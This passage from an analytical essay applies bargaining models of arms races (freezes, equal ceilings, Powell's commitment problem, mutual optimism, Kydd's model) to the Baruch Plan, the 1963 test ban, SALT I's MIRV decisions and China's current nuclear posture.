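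There is evidence that the Soviet Union opposed the Baruch Plan because it preserved the American lead, and also that Stalin would have insisted on building a bomb under any plan. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center commentary on papers from Stalin's files, notes that Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, condemned the plan in October 1946 as a device for keeping the American monopoly. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was defending a policy he had carried out, but Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, which supports Gromyko's account.

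The Americans might well have stopped short of the last stage. They disagreed widely about how long their monopoly would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the country's wartime science, warned that others could catch up within four years. From November 1945 onwards, General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually estimated twenty years. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and he claimed that December that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of world output. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Truman's belief in a long monopoly came directly from Groves. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

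According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch and his associates preferred no deal to one on weaker terms, because they expected the United States to remain dominant in atomic weapons for decades without a deal. In the running example, a leader certain of winning expects 0.75 from racing, much more than an equal share is worth. Such a leader can safely offer equality if it keeps its lead until the final step and doesn't mind a refusal. Bush expected a much shorter monopoly, and in November 1945 he had proposed his own staged plan that would end with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses.

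Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail. Mistrust had grown since early 1945, and news of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 turned many Americans against sharing control. By the middle of the year the American administration was negotiating only for propaganda, and the Soviet Union also wanted to learn what it could about the American programme. Vanity played a part too, as Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report. He also left himself little room to compromise by making so much of the veto in public, although critics pointed out that the veto would hardly matter if the system broke down and the powers were considering war.

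Soviet dislike of inspection is another possible explanation, but the evidence is mixed. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. He may have wanted only to look reasonable, since one of his scientific advisers had complained that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. The Soviet plan would also have kept the Soviet veto over atomic matters in the Council. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped Baruch's plan.

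### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but still allowed them underground.

A ban on testing roughly freezes what each side knows about its weapons, and some American officials supported one for that reason. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that the United States should be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon by the end of the year. Burr and Montford stress the panel's conclusion that a ban would leave the United States with important technical advantages. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials also wanted to keep the lead, but believed this required more tests.

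In a 1961 memorandum in the State Department's published records, a US official who signed himself "Bob K" wrote that it was "kidding ourselves" to expect a real lead over the Soviet Union while both sides conducted nuclear tests. If he was right, stopping the tests on both sides would have left each side's chance of winning about the same.

In a memorandum to Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) disputed supporters' expectation that a comprehensive test ban would preserve American superiority. They wrote that the Soviet Union already led in very powerful bombs and had tested one of about 58 megatons. They added that it could develop new weapons through secret underground tests too small for the Americans to detect. John McCone (1963), in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to Secretary of Defense*, accepted that an effective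 ban would freeze the existing state of nuclear weapons. He objected to this because the Soviet Union would keep its lead in warheads of 13 to 100 megatons. He expected the United States to have many more missiles but still concluded that it would be at a disadvantage.

McCone's objection shows why it is hard to assign a single x to a freeze. A freeze preserves every existing lead, including those held by the side that is behind overall, so its value depends on which weapons matter most. McNamara, assessing the same two arsenals as McCone, told the Senate in August that American nuclear forces were "manifestly superior", according to *Highlights of Secretary McNamara’s Senate Testimony Today*, an unsourced summary of the hearing. He cited the number of missiles and the greater force American designers got from each pound of a small or medium-sized weapon.

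Exempting underground tests made a test ban more attractive to the Americans. In their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged such a treaty mainly by its effect on relative strength. They thought the United States would start with an advantage in underground testing, where it had more experience, and that the limited treaty carried fewer risks than a comprehensive one. They also thought it might prolong the Soviet lead in the largest bombs. On balance they called the limited treaty militarily disadvantageous and said only overriding non-military reasons could justify it.

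A month later the Chiefs supported ratification. *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty* (1963), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that all the military chiefs supported the treaty only if underground testing continued. During the Senate debate, in a speech printed in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a senator said that every committee witness except the physicist Edward Teller believed that the United States was superior and that the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks. He added that the government intended to stay superior through intensive underground testing. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber and missile force, told senators in a secret hearing that the treaty was not in the country's interest. Time reported that he doubted the United States could or would keep its superiority under the treaty. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

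Officials' private advice is better evidence of what they believed than the claims they made to win over the Senate. The Bethe panel's report is therefore better evidence than the speeches of 1963, and the Chiefs' July memorandum is serious evidence against the view that the treaty simply protected an American lead. Even so, supporters and opponents both asked whether the treaty would leave the United States relatively stronger or weaker.

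Soviet thinking is harder to establish. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". A laggard that sees itself this way should prefer a freeze to a race, as the laggard in the example does when it takes 0.20 instead of 0.03. Soviet negotiators tried to link the treaty to a non-aggression pact between the two blocs. The American and British envoys supported the idea only in words, and the Soviet Union signed anyway, so it presumably thought the treaty worth having without the pact.

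Both governments had reasons to sign that had little to do with who was ahead. In 1954 an American test exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the eight its designers expected. It dangerously contaminated about 5,000 square miles, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Public fear of fallout grew around the world, and a ban on atmospheric tests addressed it directly. President Kennedy also worried that fifteen or more countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He particularly wanted to stop China from getting them, while the Soviet Union feared a nuclear-armed West Germany.

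The dispute over inspections largely explains why the treaty was only partial. A comprehensive ban would also have frozen much of the competition, but the talks on it failed after years of argument about how many inspections to allow. The Americans had treated eight to ten a year as sufficient, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev suggested two or three. The limited treaty avoided the problem because each side could watch for atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory.

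Inspection also complicates any comparison between the Baruch Plan of 1946 and the 1963 test ban treaty. The plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, while the treaty required no inspections in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government may have rejected the plan and accepted the treaty for that reason, regardless of how either affected the American lead.

The amount of a lead that a limit preserves may also affect how much inspection a laggard will accept. In the example, a laggard gains 0.17 from a freeze and 0.47 from an equal ceiling. If inspectors would expose weaknesses it wants to hide, it can count that exposure as a loss from joining. A loss of 0.20 would make it refuse the freeze but still accept the equal ceiling. A leader that insists on keeping its whole lead can therefore demand less inspection before the laggard refuses.

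## Leads that are expected to shrink

A side's winning probability is an estimate made on a particular date. Two leaders may both put their chances at 0.8 today, while one expects the same odds in ten years and the other expects to have fallen behind. The joining condition does not distinguish between them because it contains only today's p, but the leader that expects to fall behind has more reason to act soon.

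The leader's current chance of winning, p, already accounts for anything the laggard might do during a race that starts now. Here, a lead is shrinking if the leader would have worse odds in a race that started later. This can happen during long negotiations, or under a treaty that leaves the laggard free to build up its industry or copy the leader's methods.

### Locking in a lead or using it

Suppose both sides expect the laggard's chance of winning to rise from 0.2 to 0.7 over the next few years, so that the leader's falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Racing is worth 0.57 to the leader now but will be worth only 0.12 later. The leader can try to preserve its advantage with a treaty based on today's odds, such as the freeze worth 0.80. Or it can use its lead while it lasts, by racing at once, demanding concessions or even attacking.

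Some leading states can't use their lead, perhaps because the legislature won't fund a faster programme. An equal ceiling, worth 0.50, then looks much better to them. It is worth 0.07 less than racing now, but 0.38 more than racing after the laggard has risen. A government in this position may press for a limit it would have refused if it could race now.

The rising laggard would rather wait than accept a freeze now. A freeze would give it 0.20, compared with 0.03 from racing today, but if it can put off any agreement until its chance of winning is 0.7, it can count on at least 0.48. The leader may race first, however, so with these numbers the laggard should accept the freeze only if it thinks the chance that the leader will otherwise race now is more than about 62%.

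In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower raised the possibility of starting a war while the United States was ahead. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) quotes a letter in which Eisenhower worried about the cost of staying far enough ahead to deter an attack. If that cost continued indefinitely, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether they had a duty "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

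Eisenhower apparently believed that deterrence would work, so his concern was the expense. Powell shows that the expense of deterrence can be enough to cause a war. If two very patient states together spend a fifth of their resources on arms every year, and a war would destroy only 15% of those resources, at least one of them would rather fight than keep spending.

Hitler told a conference in November 1937 that Germany's relative military strength would peak in 1943–45, and that he was determined to seize more territory by then at the latest.

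### Powell's commitment problem

Powell's main argument is about two states that fight even though each fully knows the other's strength. They have to divide benefits that arrive every year, and nobody can enforce their promises about future years. Either state can use force to secure an expected share of all future benefits, but fighting destroys some of them. The odds of winning also change over time.

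The state that is weak now but rising needs to offer its rival enough to prevent an attack. It can hand over everything there is to share this year and promise generous shares later. But the rival knows that once the rising state is strong, it won't accept less than it could then get by fighting. If the most the rising state can credibly offer is worth less than the rival can get by fighting today, the rival fights.

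For a preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before the odds turn against it, Powell obtains a simple condition. Let d be the fraction of the benefits that war destroys and Δ the rise in the weaker state's chance of winning. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the shift in the chance of winning has to be larger than 0.25. If war destroys half, no shift is large enough, because the largest possible shift, from certain defeat to certain victory, is 1. Preventive war is therefore a poor way to use a lead over a rival that can retaliate with many nuclear weapons. An arms build-up usually costs much less than a war, so the same shift is more likely to set off an arms race than a war.

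In the running example, the leader races now if it expects a later bargain to give it less than 0.57. After its rise, the laggard will renegotiate and demand at least what it could then get by racing:

| Laggard's later chance of winning | Least the laggard will then accept | Most the leader can keep | Leader's gain over racing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no rise) | 0.03 | 0.97 | +0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.13 |
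| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.61 | +0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.43 | −0.14 |

If the laggard will rise only to 0.5, the leader can still get up to 0.70, so a deal is still possible. If the laggard will rise to 0.7, the leader can keep at most 0.52, so it races. The turning point is about 0.64.

The general condition for racing now is

(1 − r)Δ > r + 2rD + 2c.

The right-hand side is the width of the acceptable range, 0.40 in the example, so the laggard's chance has to rise by more than about 0.44. In Powell's general rule, which has the same form, bargaining breaks down when the shift in what a side can get by force exceeds the surplus the two sides save by not using force. The condition doesn't depend on the leader's present odds, provided the laggard would be willing to race. With no risk of disaster (r = 0), a rise of just over 0.10 would make the leader race.

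### What the example leaves out

The table is based on the best bargain the leader could get after the laggard's rise. If the leader instead expects an equal split of the gains from agreement, it will race now whenever it expects the laggard to rise above about 0.42. So if it expects the laggard to reach 0.5, a deal is possible but far from assured.

The example also makes a deal harder to reach by leaving out the interim period in which Powell's rising state, while still weak, can make large concessions. If the laggard gave up everything during such a period, the leader would do better to wait, even with a later share of only 0.52, as long as the interim made up more than about a tenth of the total value at stake.

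The example also treats the rise as certain, but forecasts of a rival's growth are often wrong. If the laggard would otherwise stay at 0.2, the leader needs to be about 89% sure of a rise to 0.7 before racing is better than the best deal it could hope for. The leader must also be able to settle the race before the laggard's growth changes today's odds.

### Other obstacles as commitment problems

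Powell extended the argument to two obstacles that Fearon had kept separate: prizes that states can't divide and governments that like to gamble. In both cases, the rivals could hold a lottery with the same odds as the contest and save its cost. In the running example, the lottery would be worth as much to each side as a freeze that kept the odds. Powell compares this to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves money only if the loser can't ignore the ruling and go to court. The lottery has the same problem, because a state that lost the draw could still build its weapons.

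He also qualified Fearon's warning about concessions that suddenly change the chance of winning, as giving up an entire class of weapon might. If the side making the concession has all the bargaining power, only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) is sure to cause a war, where d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, that threshold is 0.25. If the side demanding the concession has the bargaining power, a jump of any size can cause a war.

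A first-strike advantage creates the same difficulty very quickly. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to attack first, which would reduce the state's own chance of winning.

### Why a binding limit solves the problem

In the example, the leader races because it expects the laggard to renegotiate. Suppose instead that both sign a limit worth 0.70 to the leader and 0.30 to the laggard, and neither can change it later. The leader gains 0.13 over racing now and the laggard gains 0.27, so the laggard has a strong interest in binding itself if it believes the leader would otherwise race. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the trouble with a mere promise is that both states know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant, even though both would prefer a guarantee of restraint to fighting.

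Once its chance of winning has risen to 0.7, the laggard could get 0.48 by leaving the limit and racing, which is 0.18 more than its share. The limit binds only if the penalty for leaving is larger than that gain. The limit can also keep the laggard's chance from rising. If the chance stays at 0.2, leaving would get the laggard only 0.03, which is less than its share, so it has no incentive to leave. A ban on testing may prevent the rise, if the laggard cannot rely on a weapon it has never tested.

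### Multiple warheads in SALT I

A MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) lets one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. In 1970 the United States was beginning to deploy missiles with MIRVs, and the Soviet Union had not yet tested any. The two countries were then negotiating in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In May 1972 the talks produced the treaty on missile defences and an Interim Agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

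American officials thought this suited them. In *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), they argued that the agreement should be compared with the situation the United States would face without one, which is also the comparison in the joining condition. They judged the United States superior in warheads and said it was "stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own". According to the Time essay *A New Approach to Arms Control*, the totals also matched the forces the Pentagon had chosen long before anyone thought of arms control.

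The lead did not last. The Soviet Union first tested MIRVs in 1973 and began to deploy them in the middle of the decade. Its new missiles could lift heavier loads than the American ones. According to the OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, part of the Pentagon's official history, this was alarming because a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have destroyed the best American land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

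By 1974 Henry Kissinger was trying to limit the weapons that SALT I did not cover. The best he could get that year was a ceiling of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs on each side, according to the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2016). In a memoir extract that Time printed as *The Detente Dilemma*, he recalled that some officials had wanted to hold the Soviet Union to 360 land-based missiles with MIRVs. A limit of 1,000 had seemed intolerable in 1974, he wrote, but the ceiling in the next agreement, SALT II, was 1,200. According to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*, the two countries' arsenals grew by a combined 12,000 warheads in the decade after SALT I.

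Kissinger told reporters on 3 December 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully in 1969 and 1970". Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) calls this the closest he came to second-guessing his record as a negotiator. A later article on the blog disputes the suggestion that he had not understood the problem, and maintains that he and every other key participant knew warhead numbers would rise sharply. A critic in the Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist* likewise recalled that the Senate had urged negotiators to deal with MIRVs in time, and that Kissinger ignored this advice.

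His regret matters less if the Soviet Union would have refused a ban anyway. Kissinger believed its leaders were not ready to agree to one, and the offers each side made in 1970 partly support him. The United States proposed to ban both testing and deployment but insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let it catch up, as one would expect from a side that was behind but gaining.

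However, an American told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that senior Soviet officials thought their government would have accepted a ban on MIRV tests. They understood that the United States would then have tested a MIRV and the Soviet Union would not have, but they believed the benefits justified it. This is a second-hand report of what officials thought their superiors would have done, so it cannot settle whether the Soviet government would have accepted a ban. The American government also did not press hard for one. Kienenger's *Diverting the Arms Race* describes a struggle between supporters of a ban in the State Department and opponents in the White House and the Pentagon.

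A ban was also harder to verify once testing was over. Each country could watch the other's missile tests from a distance, but after a MIRV had passed its tests, an observer might have to look inside a missile to know whether it carried one. Many people concluded that the chance of a ban had ended around 1970. Potter (1977) called that a myth, but even the view he rejected implies that a ban was practical before the American tests finished.

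A high chance of winning is not enough to explain the American choice easily. In the running example, even a leader certain of victory gets only 0.75 from racing, less than the 0.80 from freezing a lead of that size. The officials who opposed a ban may have thought the race much cheaper and safer than the example assumes. They may also have doubted that a ban would preserve the American lead, since the Soviet Union had more missiles and the United States used MIRVs to help offset them.

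Kienenger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger hoped to restore American superiority but misjudged how fast the Soviet MIRV programme would move. A better forecast would have given them a stronger reason to seek a ban, because a few years' lead in warheads was unlikely to win the competition outright, and only a limit could have preserved it.

### China and nuclear limits

China now trails the United States and Russia in nuclear weapons but is gaining on them. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimated in July that China had about 620 warheads and said they believed its arsenal was growing faster than any other country's. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also gives 620, compared with 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The two estimates for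 China are not independent, since Kristensen also works on nuclear weapons for SIPRI.

The Chinese government has refused for years to join negotiations on limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In 2025 its foreign ministry called the idea "neither reasonable nor realistic" and said that China had a different security environment and nuclear policy, according to TRT World's *Beijing rejects Trump’s call to include China in denuclearisation talks with Russia*.

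After New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China would not take part in talks "at this stage". His colleague Mao Ning said the United States had a special and primary responsibility to disarm, according to Infobae's *China ve "injusto e irracional" exigir a Pekín participar en las conversaciones* (2026). She also accused Washington of using a supposed Chinese threat as a pretext for its military build-up in the Asia-Pacific.

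The American position fits a leader that wants to lock in its lead. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that arms control was impossible without China "because of their vast and rapidly growing stockpile". President Trump had predicted in 2025 that China would catch up within five years. To reach even the 3,748 warheads that the American government reported for 2023, China would have to add about 630 a year.

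The actual rate is uncertain, but every recent estimate is far lower. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025*, put the arsenal at about 600 in March 2025, and their estimate rose by only 20 in sixteen months. Outlook India attributes to SIPRI an estimate of around 100 new warheads a year since 2023, which doesn't fit that small rise. The Pentagon's December 2025 report also describes slower production, with a stockpile in the low 600s through 2024. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, objects that the Pentagon has a record of underestimating Chinese growth. He quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2025 that China had outpaced every earlier American estimate.

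Longer-term forecasts still show China's arsenal growing. Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted* cites a projection of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and Breaking Defense (2025) gives a projected maximum of 1,500 for 2035, less than a third of what either the United States or Russia has now. China could close the gap in long-range land-based missiles much sooner, possibly by the end of this decade.

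If influence were proportional to warheads, a freeze today would give China about 0.11 of the combined influence of China and the United States. If China had 1,500 warheads and the American total didn't change, its share would be about 0.23. Influence surely isn't proportional, because a few hundred warheads that can survive an attack may deter nearly as well as thousands. Still, a government that valued numbers at all would have a reason to wait before accepting a freeze. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, argues that the build-up came largely from a belief that apparent Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness. A freeze would preserve that apparent weakness. But Zhao also says that many senior Chinese officials know little about the government's nuclear strategy, so outsiders should be cautious about its motives.

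Disputes outside the nuclear competition have also kept China away from talks. It met with the United States in November 2023 to discuss nuclear arms control, then declined further talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains no limits on arsenals and no timetable for negotiating any. Xi Jinping called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), his statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first. He may have been signalling some flexibility, but Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic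 Summit*, reports that China still insists on the condition.

That morning, Trump told Fox News that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. If he described the offer accurately, China was asking for much less than equality. The United States would still have had about 3,000 warheads to China's 620, and China's share on the rough proportional measure would have risen from 0.11 to 0.17. Trump said a cut of that size was "a hard thing for me to do".

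## When the two sides disagree about who would win

So far the two sides have agreed about the odds, so if the leader puts its chance of winning at 0.8, the laggard puts its own at 0.2. But governments may well disagree, because each knows more about its own shipyards and laboratories than about its rival's. If both like what they see at home, their estimates can add up to more than 1, which political scientists call mutual optimism. A leader at 0.8 and a laggard at 0.4 are mutually optimistic even though the laggard expects to lose, because the estimates need only be inconsistent with each other, as Fey and Ramsay point out in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007).

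If two rivals each put their own chance of winning at about one half, their estimates are consistent because they add up to 1, even if neither side knows much about who would win. This shared uncertainty can make it easier to agree on a limit. Agreement is harder when each side is confident that it would win.

### How much disagreement a limit can survive

Let p₁ be the leader's estimate of its own chance and p₂ the laggard's estimate of its own. Each side still needs a share of at least (1 − r)p − rD − c, with its own estimate as p. A limit can satisfy both only if the two minimum shares add up to no more than 1, which means that

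p₁ + p₂ ≤ (1 + 2rD + 2c) / (1 − r).

With the example's numbers, the right-hand side is 1.30/0.9, or about 1.44.

| Leader's estimate | Laggard's estimate | Sum | Least the leader accepts | Most the laggard concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.525 | 0.475 |

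If both sides put their chances of winning at 0.70, they can agree on only a narrow range of terms, and at 0.75 they can't agree on any. The estimates in the third and fourth rows have the same sum, so the ranges are equally narrow, but the acceptable terms are quite different. Pessimism widens the range. If both sides put their chances at 0.40, they would accept any x from 0.21 to 0.79.

The cut-off for the sum of the two sides' estimates depends on how wasteful the race is. With no risk of disaster, it falls to 1.10, so no limit would be acceptable to both sides if each put its own chance of winning at 0.56. With a one-in-five risk of disaster, the cut-off would be about 1.88, and even two very confident rivals could agree on a limit.

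A sum of 1.44 exceeds the true total by 0.44, which is also how much the laggard's chance had to rise before the leader would race at once. The two amounts match because in both cases the sides' claims add up to more than the prize. Here the claims rest on different beliefs about the same race, while in the earlier case they rested on the odds at different dates.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who is ahead

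The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave a well-known argument for settling rules early in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a study of constitutional choice. In its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a person choosing a rule for collective decisions weighs the harm that other people's choices may do to him against the time and effort of reaching agreement. *Constitutional Uncertainties* explains that if he knew which proposals were coming, he would want a high voting threshold for the ones he disliked and a low one for the ones he liked. But he has to choose one general rule for many decisions he can't foresee, so he has a reason to pick a rule he could accept on either side of a vote.

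Oran Young, in *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989), applied similar reasoning to agreements between states, mainly over natural resources and the environment. His negotiators know which countries they represent, unlike the people in John Rawls's thought experiment, who do not know their place in society. But they are unsure how a rule will affect their country over the years, which gives them a reason to prefer arrangements that are fair to everyone.

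In the running example, suppose weapon tests next year will show that one side has a 0.8 chance of winning, but nobody yet knows which side. Racing after the tests will be worth 0.57 to one side and 0.03 to the other, so each now expects 0.30 from racing. Before the tests, both would sign an equal ceiling worth 0.50 to each, but afterward the new leader would refuse it because racing would be worth more to that side.

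Signing early matters less if the two sides can adjust the terms later. After the tests they could agree on a ratio, perhaps one worth 0.77 to the leader and 0.23 to the laggard, the middle of the acceptable range. Before the tests, each side has an even chance of either share, which averages 0.50, so a side that doesn't mind risk loses nothing by waiting. A cautious side does lose, because with the square-root utility used earlier, the equal ceiling gives a utility of about 0.71 and waiting gives an average of 0.68. Shared ignorance is therefore most useful when governments are cautious, or when the only practical limit is an equal one, such as a ban.

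The veil of uncertainty also has to last long enough, or the limit has to hold after it ends. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) represents this veil with correlated strategies, in which players tie their moves to a shared random signal. They can all do better this way than by acting separately, but the signal eventually arrives and may favour one of them. A side that signed an equal ceiling and then learned it had a 0.8 chance of winning would gain 0.07 by returning to an open race. Powell found the same difficulty with settling a dispute by lottery.

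Uncertainty about a rival's forces is less likely to encourage limits than uncertainty about who would win. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) quotes Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two founders of arms control theory, who argued that when both sides know their information is poor, they have strong motives "to err on the upward side". Each builds more than it would need if it could see what the other was doing. A government can therefore want an equal limit because it is unsure about the future, but decide not to risk one because it knows too little about its rival's present strength.

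### Should confident rivals think again?

Fey and Ramsay doubted that mutual optimism could lead rational governments to war, and they used a dice game to explain why. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They then announce at the same time whether they want to play. If both do, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee whatever the result. If either declines, nothing happens.

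Suppose Alice rolls a 4. Three of Bob's possible rolls are lower and only two are higher, so playing looks worthwhile. But Bob would reason the same way and play only with a 4, 5 or 6, and against those numbers Alice can at best tie. She should decline, and so should Bob when he rolls a 4. A 5 can at best tie against the remaining 5s and 6s, so they should both decline with a 5 too. Two players with 6s would then tie and pay the fee for nothing, so neither ever plays.

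In the general proof, the two states' true chances of winning add up to 1 in every situation where they would fight, so their average chances across all such situations also add up to 1. A settlement is worth 1 in total, but fighting is worth less because of the damage it does. The two states therefore cannot both do better, on average, by fighting than by settling. If both know that they are about to fight, at least one should conclude that it has overrated its chances, and should settle.

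Racing is wasteful too, so Fey and Ramsay's reasoning also applies to it. If two rational governments each put their own chance of winning at 0.75, each should treat the other's willingness to race as evidence that it has itself missed something.

The proof requires the two sides to start with the same beliefs and to differ only because they have since received different information. It still holds under some kinds of bad reasoning, such as when leaders ignore unwelcome news or fail to notice what the absence of a report implies. But it can fail if the two sides start with different beliefs that no information explains. For example, an admiral who is simply convinced that his nation produces better sailors has no reason to change his mind when a foreign admiral shows equal confidence.

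Slantchev and Tarar objected in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that Fey and Ramsay's model lets either state impose a settlement on a rival that would rather fight. That assumption fits arms limits especially poorly, because a government that wants a limit cannot sign an agreement on its rival's behalf.

They offered another account, in which optimism causes war by leading a state to make a stingy offer. Their argument also applies to a race. Suppose the laggard knows whether its chance of winning is 0.2 (weak) or 0.5 (strong), the leader does not, and the leader can make one final offer. A weak laggard would accept a share of 0.03, while a strong one needs 0.30. If the leader offers 0.30, it is sure of keeping 0.70. If it offers 0.03, it keeps 0.97 when the laggard is weak, but gets a race worth only 0.30 when the laggard is strong. The low offer has the higher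 expected value if the leader puts the chance of a strong laggard below about 40%.

A leader that puts that chance at 30% rates its own chance of winning at 0.71. If the laggard is in fact strong, the two estimates add up to only 1.21, and any limit worth between about 0.49 and 0.70 to the leader would have suited both. They race anyway, because the leader guessed wrong about what the laggard would accept. No limit can work once the sum reaches the cut-off of 1.44, but a much smaller disagreement can stop a deal when each side has to guess the other's estimate.

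Fey and Ramsay had already criticised models of this kind for not letting a state raise its offer after a refusal, even though it then knows that its opponent is strong and would gladly offer more. Slantchev and Tarar replied that a refusal may not reveal enough to change the state's mind. If the opponent could be weak, moderate or strong, a refusal might rule out only the weak type, and the state might then try another low offer. They also showed that if a satisfied state could always prevent war by reopening talks, it would never concede anything, because its rival could never fight without its consent.

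Fey and Ramsay's criticism applies more strongly to arms races than to wars. Battleships take years to build, so a government whose rival refuses its terms in January can offer better ones in June. Among rational governments, disagreement about who would win should therefore delay a limit more often than it prevents one, unless the race moves so fast that one side wins, or both suffer a disaster, before they have learned enough to agree.

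Fey and Ramsay later studied cases in which either side can choose to fight. These are closer to an arms race, where either side can refuse a limit. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), they argued that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war in such cases. In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), they showed that one optimistic side is enough to create some risk of war.

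The 2019 paper includes an example in which two pessimistic countries may fight. Each has an army of type A, B or C, with equal probability. Types A and B are evenly matched, but either has a 65% chance of beating type C. Peace is worth 0.50 to each country. Suppose war lowers each country's payoff by 0.10. A country with a type A army wins 55% of the time on average, so war seems to be worth only 0.45. But its choice matters only if the other country is willing to keep the peace. If only countries with type C armies are willing, war against a willing country is worth 0.55, so the country fights. In another equilibrium all countries keep the peace, so the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other.

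The same inference could prevent agreement on an arms limit. If one government seems eager to sign, its rival has reason to suspect that the other side's programme is in trouble, and may then decide to race. A government that is behind would therefore have a reason to hide how badly it wants a treaty.

### Kydd's model: racing to find out

The political scientist Andrew Kydd took up the idea that racing can settle a disagreement about strength. His model formalises deterrence theory, which holds that wars start when states fail to show enough strength to discourage a challenger. In the competing spiral model, wars start because threats make other states feel insecure. Jervis illustrated both theories with Britain and Germany in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, writing that threats may have led to war in 1914 but British conciliation led to war in 1939.

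Kydd, in *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000), modelled what he called the hawk perspective. Arlt, in *Arms Races and the Onset of War* (2018), sets out the model's moves. Two states dispute something they can divide, and some division is already in place. State 1 proposes a new one, which State 2 accepts or rejects. State 1 then decides what fraction of its income to spend on arms, and State 2 does the same. State 1 makes a second proposal, which State 2 accepts or rejects. Finally, State 1 and then State 2 can attack.

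The chance of winning a war depends on how much each state spends on arms, so a rich state can match a poor one while giving up a smaller share of its income. Money spent on arms can't be spent on consumption. Each state in effect chooses whether to spend little and make a concession, spend enough to deter the other from demanding a change, or spend enough to demand a change itself. The richer a state is, the more likely it is to choose the highest level of spending.

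If both sides know each other's income, they can work out in advance where the race would end. They agree on a division that reflects their strength in the first round of bargaining, then spend only what they need to protect it. They still arm, but they avoid a war and the extra spending of a race.

Kydd then supposed that State 2 does not know whether State 1 is rich or poor. A rich State 1 could afford to arm until it got a better division, while a poor one could only defend the existing division. Both types demand more, since a poor state gains if its bluff works. What happens next depends on State 2's beliefs:

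- If State 2 thinks State 1 is probably rich, it gives way. There is no race, and a poor State 1 gets away with its bluff.
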